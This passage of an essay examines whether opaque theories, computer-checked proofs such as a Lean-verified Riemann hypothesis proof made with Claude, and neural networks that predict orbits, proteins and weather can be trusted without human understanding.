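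Berkeley would have objected to the second row. He thought mathematicians had no idea of a fluxion, Newton's name for a rate of change, beyond its symbol, so part of the content was missing there too. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. But the rules were explicit enough for Berkeley to point to the exact step he thought was wrong, and for later mathematicians to repair it.

A neural network is also an explicit theory, since it is a very long formula that anyone with the file can copy and calculate with. But a person can do both without knowing which observations would contradict it. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems, which predicted orbits accurately from a patchwork of statistical regularities and acquired no representation of gravity. Newton's law applies to a falling apple as directly as to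 a planet, but nobody could have told from inspecting the patchwork whether it applied to apples at all.

When a theory states its claims, people can also keep the correct ones and drop the wrong ones. Charles Darwin did not know how parents pass traits to their offspring, and in the 1860s he guessed that every cell sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. The guess was wrong, but biologists could reject it and keep natural selection because he had stated the two ideas separately. If an opaque model contained a similar mistake, its users might notice some wrong predictions but would not know which part of the model to remove.

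A person using such a model therefore relies on tested outcomes, much as a doctor prescribing metformin does, though the doctor has more reason to rely on them. Every metformin tablet contains the same molecule, and doctors prescribe it for a few purposes that trials can examine one at a time. A general theory makes predictions about indefinitely many situations, and success in some of them may be little evidence of success in the rest.

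The comparison applies to only some of what an AI system might produce. If a system proposed a short equation relating familiar quantities and nobody knew why it held, physicists would be in the position Newton was in with gravity, and that history would be a good precedent for using the equation.

### The failures that history leaves out

The four cases show that people can be right to use something before they can explain it. Astronomers would have gained nothing by waiting until 1915 to calculate with Newton's law. But the cases give little support to the claim that understanding always follows. It came after long delays for gravitation and the calculus, remains in dispute for quantum mechanics, and is incomplete for metformin.

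These examples are also a biased sample. People remember Newton's law because it succeeded, and have mostly forgotten the unexplained rules that failed. To judge how safe it is to rely on a rule that works but is unexplained, one would need to know how many rules looked equally good at the time and later failed.

Metformin and its relatives give a rough idea, from one small family of drugs, of how treatments used before anyone understood them turn out. Doctors tried galegine, a compound from the plant that led to metformin, on patients in the 1920s. *The Current and Potential Therapeutic Use of Metformin* reports that its effects were short and patients tolerated it poorly. *History of current non-insulin medications for diabetes mellitus* mentions two synthetic compounds that doctors gave up in the same period because they were toxic. It also mentions three that arrived in the 1950s, metformin,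 phenformin and buformin. Of these six drugs, only metformin is still in wide use.

Phenformin and buformin were more potent than metformin, and according to *Metformin: From Diabetes to Cancer*, doctors in the United States and Europe used them widely in the 1960s. Both left the market there in the late 1970s because they too often caused lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They did lower blood glucose, so a test of that outcome alone would have favoured them. *Metformin: When Should We Fear Lactic Acidosis?* gives an explanation that doctors lacked at the time. Phenformin binds strongly to part of the cell's energy machinery and stays in the body longer than metformin. The kidneys clear only 35 per cent of phenformin, but they remove about 90 per cent of a dose of metformin within a day.

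Theories that come with an explanation can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera killed more Londoners in low-lying districts, which he attributed to foul air collecting there. As Djajadikerta points out, the pattern was real, but it arose because these districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Farr's rule could have predicted where the next outbreak would be worst, but people who acted on his explanation would have tried to clean the air and kept drinking the water. The vortex theory also explained planetary motion clearly and was wrong. A fair comparison with unexplained theories would therefore count the failures of explained ones too, and nobody has made that count for science as a whole.

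It would be easier in medicine to compare discoveries that were understood when first used with those that were not, because records of approved drugs include those that doctors later abandoned. Researchers could take every drug approved in a given decade, group the drugs by how well their mechanisms were understood at the time, and compare how often those in each group turned out to be harmful or useless. This would show how much an explanation adds to a successful trial, though only for drugs, which are tested before regulators approve them.

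## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

A correct mathematical proof covers every case of its theorem, whereas a successful drug trial leaves open how the drug will act in patients who differ from the participants. A computer can establish that a proof is correct. Since the 1970s, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about computer proofs that no person can follow from beginning to end. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system released such a proof for the most famous open problem in mathematics.

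### Tymoczko's objection to computer proofs

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They showed that any map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and that the smallest such map could not contain any of them, so no such map exists. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements, far too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

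The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not an ordinary proof. He held that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, which means reading it from start to finish and seeing that it is right. Nobody could survey this one, so people who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as they would rely on a laboratory experiment. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues could follow his early proofs. Simon's later proofs were too long to publish, so he just assured everyone that he had checked them, and Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought the appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

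The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof lets people find out whether it is correct but doesn't make it correct. If so, a proof that nobody can survey may still be good, provided there is another reliable way to check it. Teller seems right about correctness, but surveying a proof often also showed mathematicians why the theorem holds, and his argument doesn't restore that understanding.

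Human referees can also struggle with such proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Their proof too relied on long computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees said after four years' work that they were 99 per cent sure of it. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales announced a project in January 2003 to produce a formal proof, which was completed in August 2014.

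The largest of these earlier proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their program reduced the more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the longer list to about a trillion cases, eliminated them all, and produced a 200-terabyte proof. A second program checked it. The proof shows that every case fails at 7,825 but does not otherwise explain why the limit lies there.

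### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the machine-checked proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in the early 2010s. The process has six parts:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement in Lean's language.
2. Each term in the statement needs a definition, which uses other definitions, down to a few basic notions. Most authors take theirs from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.
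3. The proof may assume only certain axioms. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that is not empty, and the third allows it to treat equivalent objects as equal. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a hidden assumption would show up there, as would a gap that the author had marked as unfinished.
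4. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually with many shortcuts. A large program called the elaborator expands these into a much longer proof in a minimal language.
5. A small program called the kernel checks the expanded proof step by step against fixed rules.
6. Lean can export the expanded proof as a plain file, which other people can check with kernels of their own.

In the fifth step, the kernel treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. Take the statement "if A and B, then B and A". A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second. A proof of the whole statement is a small program that takes such a pair and swaps its members. The kernel confirms that the result has a proof of B first and a proof of A second, and accepts the program as a proof. This check does not depend on what A and B mean. Proofs of deep theorems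 consist of an enormous number of such inferences, and the kernel checks each the same way.

The elaborator can be as complicated as its developers like, because the kernel will reject any faulty proof it produces. Users therefore mainly have to trust the kernel, which is why de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, emphasises that it is small and that others can check exported proofs independently. For the same reason, it is not circular to use the kernel to check a proof written by an AI system. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that a language model is statistical and can make mistakes, whereas a proof checker applies explicit rules literally.

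Proof checkers have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of a few lines appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions another bug from the summer of 2026, in the kernel itself, which briefly let a false "disproof" of a well-known conjecture pass. Kernels written separately in different programming languages are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a proof that several of them accept is much safer than one accepted by only one.

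### What a person still has to confirm

The kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct formal version would be that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author left out "greater than *n*", the pair 3 and 5 would prove the statement for every *n*, and Lean would correctly accept the proof even though the statement is trivial. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the one step left to humans is to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the intended question.

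For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it, more than a year before anyone had a proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ...

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's version of the conjecture likewise excludes the zeros at the negative even numbers, but it also excludes *s* = 1. Functions in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1. Excluding that point ensures that the conjecture doesn't depend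 on the value chosen.

The statement fits on one line, but the definitions it relies on could also contain a mistake. One way to test a definition is to prove known theorems from it, since some of the proofs would usually fail if the definition were wrong. Loeffler and Stoll's project did this by proving Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about primes, from definitions in the same part of the library. Such tests and careful reading by experts give good reason to trust the definitions, but a person still has to understand the statement and judge whether the definitions are right, even if nobody understands the proof.

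### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual estimate is too high by 38,263. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, that error cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and for primes below any large number x, the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, and many had proved theorems that depend on it.

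On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and, instead of a conventional paper, a proof written in Lean. The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). It also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

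In the note, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards a promising analogy and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The analogy was with an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, even counting repeated zeros separately. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have a zero repeated ten times at no more than ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge says Claude's contribution included replacing repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

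His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. He admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He could therefore explain the proof's guiding idea but not all of its parts when he presented it.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four criteria for judging any claim that Lean had verified a proof. A day after it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof met all four:

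- The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts had examined.
- Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and found that they matched.
- Lean's own kernel and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof.

The last check used only the exported file, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result in a statement endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative.

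Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published more detailed records. HeadTopics reports that a checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded a step limit, then accepted them after he raised the limit. He confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Xataka reports that he put the probability of something being wrong at "approximately zero".

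The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing is not a judgment on the proof, because the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. These rules suit conventional proofs, which can take years to check, but they also give people time to understand this one.

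A second proof may be coming. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of about 940 pages without AI, which Understanding AI reports became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says it is far from ready. Unlike Alpöge's files, the draft has an author who can explain the argument, but its argument has not been confirmed as theirs has.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had also claimed that a written version of his proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he admitted that this was a joke and apologised, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. The joke did not affect the Lean files, which anyone could download and count. He also acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary for the proof.

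Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions with the same main theorems. One, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines of code, and the other, written to be compact, has about 76,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that outside programmers had already tried to trim the original by deleting everything the main theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions until the proof was one long chain, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, while people gave direction and suggestions.

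The new versions also passed the checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact version. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine. A programmer can safely rewrite a proof this drastically only because the kernel catches every invalid step. If Sernau had cut a 1,000-page conventional proof to a fraction of its length, referees would have had to check it all over again.

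The first proof's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. According to the trimming project, the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original. The rest builds tools for that argument, including much established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain.

### Reading the proof and understanding it

A mathematician who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would read 2,880 lines a day. The table shows how long it would take, at that rate, to read the three versions and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced on 4 September.

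| Formal proof | Lines | Days of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | 17.4 million | About 6,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable version | 300,000 | About 104 |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | 76,000 | About 26 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | About 4,500 |

Reading the original proof would take one person 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years without a day off. The shortened version would take 26 days, so one person could read all of it, but ITHome reports that no mathematician had done so when it came out.

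Someone who did read it might still not understand it. Henri Poincaré compared this to watching a game of chess, where a spectator who knows only the rules can see that each move is legal but not why the player made it. A reader of the compact version could confirm every line without knowing why the argument uses theta lifts or which steps would fail if one assumption changed. The compact version may even be harder to understand than the one four times as long, because shortening it removed guidance for readers.

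Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995, and specialists had understood the argument for decades before Claude translated it into Lean. Nobody is likely to read the 13 million lines of the translation, which TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* describes. The Riemann proof had no paper like Wiles's behind it, and mathematicians lack an exposition that states its main ideas and explains how they fit together.

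Several people began to write an exposition within days. The second version of Rubinstein's, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, and he prepared it with help from three AI systems. It is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which covers events up to 30 November, reports that Rubinstein explains the core of the argument in 15 steps and finds a surprising connection between the primes and elliptic curves.

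One central idea in that account is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so anyone who can show that it is less than a million in size knows that it is zero. The actual argument is far more elaborate, but a person can at least grasp this part of the reasoning, which resembles Stepanov's use of repeated zeros.

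Two fuller write-ups have 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did a substantial part of the writing, and no independent person has fully reviewed either. Lean checks the proof but not the commentary on it, so if a write-up described the argument wrongly or gave a plausible but incorrect reason why a step works, Lean would not detect the error. Readers can find such errors more easily by comparing each passage with the corresponding Lean code, but the code does not show whether an explanation identifies the idea that matters.

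Mathematicians have therefore made real but partial progress on understanding the proof, and can outline why the theorem holds. A further test of understanding is extending the argument to new cases. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to another family of zeta functions. That would be a striking result, but it need not show that any person understands the method, because AI systems can extend proofs too. The extension is also less secure than the original proof, because a check the next day found that the new files compile but rely on three additional axioms, each standing for a theorem from the literature that nobody had formalised. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

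Mathematicians can use the original result in the meantime. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers and proved that it never gives a wrong answer if the generalised hypothesis holds. Anyone who accepts Alpöge's proof can now rely on the test unconditionally, even without understanding the proof. Mathematicians disagree about whether a proof of this kind is worth as much to mathematics as one that people understand.

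### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its October manuscripts

OpenAI had announced results on a similar scale earlier in the year, with different kinds of evidence. On 1 August it published solutions to ten problems on which progress had stalled for at least a decade. The solutions total 249 pages, according to noze, and each came with a Lean proof. A specialist could read such a result in the usual way and leave the detailed checking to the computer.

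In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. A stronger theorem normally implies the weaker one, so their result, if correct, also supports OpenAI's conclusion. But agreement between two teams is weaker evidence than a kernel accepting every step of either proof, because both teams could share a mistaken assumption.

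On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Other counts are 706 significant results (Understanding AI) and 719 manuscripts (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). Many but not all came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, The Next Web reported that month.

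For a manuscript without a formal proof, referees have to find any mistakes themselves. If one referee spent a week on each of 722 manuscripts, the work would take almost fourteen years, and a week is often too short for a difficult paper. An AI system's errors may also be harder to spot than a student's, because it writes false and true arguments with the same fluency. With a formal proof, the referee only has to check the statement, its definitions and the axioms. Mehta cautions that even the computer checks meant to confirm such results can go wrong. This could happen because of the faults in Lean described above or because the statement is badly written.

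Root.cz reports some objections to the Riemann proof's terminology and technical details, but no documented error that would refute the proof. This is to be expected when so many checkers have accepted it. The absence of reported errors would mean much less for an unformalised manuscript, since it might only show that nobody had read it carefully.

### Why mathematics allows certainty without understanding

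A theorem in Lean counts as proved when its statement follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. A program can check such a derivation from its symbols alone, without understanding what they mean. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, shows that one can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols of it. If the claim is false, the checker will detect a fault at least half the time, and after twenty independent attempts the chance of missing it is below one in a million. A reader commenting on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that Lean had made the PCP theorem obsolete for this purpose, since a kernel can read the whole proof.

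The certainty isn't absolute, because it depends on the axioms not contradicting one another. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The guarantee for con-leche and con-ron has the same limit, because it assumes set theory. The certainty also depends on the hardware and software having worked, so Tymoczko was right that experience enters into the justification. But experience also enters when a person reads a long proof and trusts their memory and attention. For the Riemann hypothesis, several separately written checkers are probably much less likely to have all gone wrong on the same file than a panel of referees would be to overlook a mistake in a thousand pages.

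Simon's colleagues on Mars had to take his word for his results. If he had written his proofs in Lean, they could have checked them without trusting him or following his reasoning. Alpöge's readers could check Claude's work this way, so they did not have to decide how reliable Claude is before accepting it.

Scientists cannot verify a theory about nature with a proof checker such as Lean alone, because the theory's truth depends on more than what follows from its assumptions. Lean could verify that Newton's law of gravity implies elliptical orbits, but it could also verify what would follow if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted. The law was wrong, and no proof checker could have found the error by examining derivations from it. An AI system could likewise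 supply a formal proof that its theory of a disease implies certain predictions, but only observation could show whether those predictions are true.

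## Whether accurate prediction shows that an opaque model is true

Suppose observation confirmed hundreds of an AI system's predictions about a disease. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether predictive success supports the conclusion that a theory is true. A written theory is true if the disease works as the theory describes. An opaque model offers no such description, so the nearest equivalent is that its internal steps follow the quantities and laws that produce the disease. Experiments on neural networks now bear on the dispute, because researchers can train a network on a simulated world whose laws they already know.

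### The no-miracles argument

In 1975, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Applied to a single theory, the argument runs as follows:

1. The theory has made many accurate predictions.
2. If it is at least approximately true, this success is what one would expect.
3. If it is not, the success is an enormous coincidence.
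4. An explanation that needs no enormous coincidence is better than one that does, and it is reasonable to believe the best explanation available.
5. So the theory is probably at least approximately true.

Philosophers who accept the conclusion are called scientific realists. Their opponent Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories needs no such explanation, because scientists discard theories that fail, just as species that are bad at escaping predators die out.

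This reply applies even better to neural networks than to human theories. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts millions of numbers to reduce the network's errors. It would be no miracle if the network then predicted cases similar to its training data well, even if its inner workings resembled nothing in nature, so the third premise fails for those cases. Training doesn't explain as easily why a network would succeed in cases very different from its training data, so the no-miracles argument still has some force there.

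### Successful theories that turned out to be false

The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the argument in 1981 by listing once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned. The list included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether, a medium supposed to carry light waves as air carries sound. He suggested that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

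Realists can dismiss some of these examples, since the theory of humours never predicted much with any precision. The ether is harder to dismiss. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition of the French Academy of Sciences with a theory of light as waves in the ether. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that under this theory a small round disc should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel's theory had correctly predicted something nobody expected, yet physicists no longer believe in the ether.

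P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that both sides neglect the base rate, the proportion of true theories among all the candidates. If 100 of 10,000 candidate theories are true, and 95 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones pass some test, then 95 true theories and 495 false ones pass, so only about one successful theory in six is true. If 5,000 of the candidates were true, 4,750 true theories and 250 false ones would pass, and success would be strong evidence of truth. Nobody knows which case is closer to real science, or even how to count the candidates. This also weakens Laudan's argument, because even a good test would produce a long list of successful false theories if most candidates were false. Magnus and Callender concluded that philosophers should stop arguing about science as a whole and look at the evidence for particular theories.

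Many realists have answered Laudan by narrowing their claim. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos held that a theory's success supports only the parts responsible for that success. Fresnel could derive the bright spot from the assumption that light spreads as waves that reinforce and cancel one another, without any particular account of what the ether was made of. Physicists kept the waves and dropped the ether, so on this view the parts that deserved belief survived.

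Critics object that realists identify these parts with hindsight. James Clerk Maxwell, who formulated the modern equations for light in the 1860s, was convinced that waves needed a medium to travel through. If he could not tell which part of his theory was dispensable, a scientist relying on a theory today may not be able to either.

An opaque model poses an earlier difficulty, because it has no separately stated assumptions to test. Fresnel, like Darwin, had stated his assumptions separately, so a physicist could remove one and see whether the rest still predicted the bright spot. Deleting some of a network's parameters can show that its predictions depended on them, but not what they represented about the world, if anything. A realist who wants to believe only the parts of a theory responsible for its success therefore can't identify any definite claims to believe.

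### Why novel predictions count for more

Magnus and Callender's advice to look at particular theories requires a way to weigh the evidence for each one. Bayes' rule provides it. If *T* is the claim that a theory is true and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

P(*T* given *E*) = P(*E* if *T*) × P(*T*) / [P(*E* if *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*E* if not *T*) × P(not *T*)].

The prior, P(*T*), is the theory's probability before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after the evidence. Suppose the prior is 0.01 and a true theory would produce the evidence with probability 0.95. The posterior then depends on how likely a false theory would be to produce the same evidence.

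| Evidence | Probability if the theory is false | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| It fits data that were already known | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| It makes a correct novel prediction | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| It makes two, independent of each other | 0.05 for each | 0.78 |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.891). The evidence hardly changes the theory's probability because a flexible model can fit almost any known data, whether or not it is true. In the second row, the calculation is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495), and the theory becomes about sixteen times as probable as before but is still probably false.

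A prediction can count as novel even when the observation came first. Astronomers had known about the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915. It counted as a novel prediction because he had not adjusted the theory to produce it, and a false theory would have been unlikely to give the right value by chance.

The third row holds only if the two predictions are independent. A false model that gets one prediction right may have picked up a pattern that also makes its similar predictions correct. If a false model that passed the first test has a 0.8 probability of passing the second, the posterior rises only from 0.16 to about 0.19. A thousand successes of the same kind may therefore be little more evidence for the model than one success.

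This matters for machine learning, where developers routinely test a network on data they kept out of its training. These data are novel in that nobody used them to build the model. But they usually come from the same source as the training data, so a network that had learned only surface patterns would probably predict them too. The probability in the second column is then closer to 0.9 than to 0.05.

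### A network that predicted orbits

The clearest example is the orbit-predicting network mentioned earlier. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) generated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system with up to ten planets moving under Newton's law of gravity. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, it scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

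The team then tested whether the network had found gravity on the way. They trained it further to state the force on each planet, giving it the true answer for 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. A network that already used forces to predict orbits should have needed little help, but its answers were poor. The team repeated the training on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to look for the formula that best described the network's answers. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the masses and *r* for the distance, Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different laws, including:

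- *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))
- *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Three of the five laws do not include distance, so under them a sun would pull on a planet equally hard from any distance. The method found Newton's law every time from the answers of a simpler program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so it could have found the law from the network's answers if they had followed it.

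A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Networks trained on records of games usually predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had never required it to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. In the same way, a network doesn't have to represent gravity if some other pattern predicts the next position just as well.

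Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, and the network had to learn which bins lay next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it could not calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. Liu's team fed similar networks continuous coordinates and added small errors to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

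| Past positions visible to the network | What its internal activity encoded best | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The gravitational force | Less accurate |
| 100 | The shape of the planet's ellipse | More accurate |

Networks given 100 positions made predictions much as Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. This method was more accurate because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. Someone choosing the most accurate network would therefore have chosen one without an exact representation of force.

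A single planet does move on an ellipse, so that description is true. But it doesn't explain why the planet moves that way, and it would not help if a third body were heavy enough to disturb the orbit. Liu and colleagues could identify both representations only because they already knew which quantities to look for, as Chen's team did with its pendulums.

### Proteins with altered chemistry

AlphaFold and its successors learned from proteins whose structures biologists had already measured. Researchers don't know the correct answer for every protein the way Vafa's team did for every orbit, but they can change a protein in ways whose effects they can predict from chemistry. For example, many proteins bind ATP, a small, negatively charged molecule that supplies cells with energy. If researchers reverse the charges in the part of a protein that holds ATP, electrical repulsion should drive the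 ATP out.

*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a computer test of such changes. Models that predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it still placed ATP in the same position, with almost the same confidence. The paper suggests that these models interpolate between training examples and do not adequately capture the physics. It adds that models of this kind tend to do worse on longer proteins, although the same physics applies to long and short proteins.

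An older experiment found the opposite error. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) reports that changing five of a protein's hundreds or thousands of amino acids could give a very different predicted structure, even though the changes count as small on biologists' standard scores. This is weaker evidence than the ATP result because a few changes can sometimes alter a real protein's shape. The experiment also tested an earlier version of the software.

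AlphaFold's successes are still real despite both results. Its record is a good reason to rely on it for the shape of an ordinary protein, which is close to its training data. The same record gives much less support for its predictions about a protein with reversed charges, because those depend on the model having learned chemistry. Kaiser and colleagues quote the biochemist Alan Fersht, who made the related point about AlphaFold 2 that predicting a protein's structure is a different task from working out how it folds.

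### Weather that the models had never seen

Weather models allow a stricter test, because researchers can remove a type of event from the training data and then see whether a network can forecast it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the network FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out the quarter of the data that contained strong tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 and above). They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

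The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. The retrained network's training data included no pressures below 988 hectopascals in the tropics. The Category 5 storms fell below 970, but its forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It did this for Hurricane Lee in 2023, but Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day.

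Another version of the network was trained with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong storms kept. It did about as well as the version trained on everything, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, and the usual scores therefore did not show that one of them would miss the most dangerous storms.

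The network had still learned something more general than a list of past storms. When the team removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, the network could forecast some of them there after learning from the other ocean. But even the version trained on all the data broke a basic physical rule. In a real cyclone, the inward push of air pressure roughly balances the outward forces from the air's circling and the earth's rotation. The network forecast the strength of the storms fairly well, but its winds and pressures lacked this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

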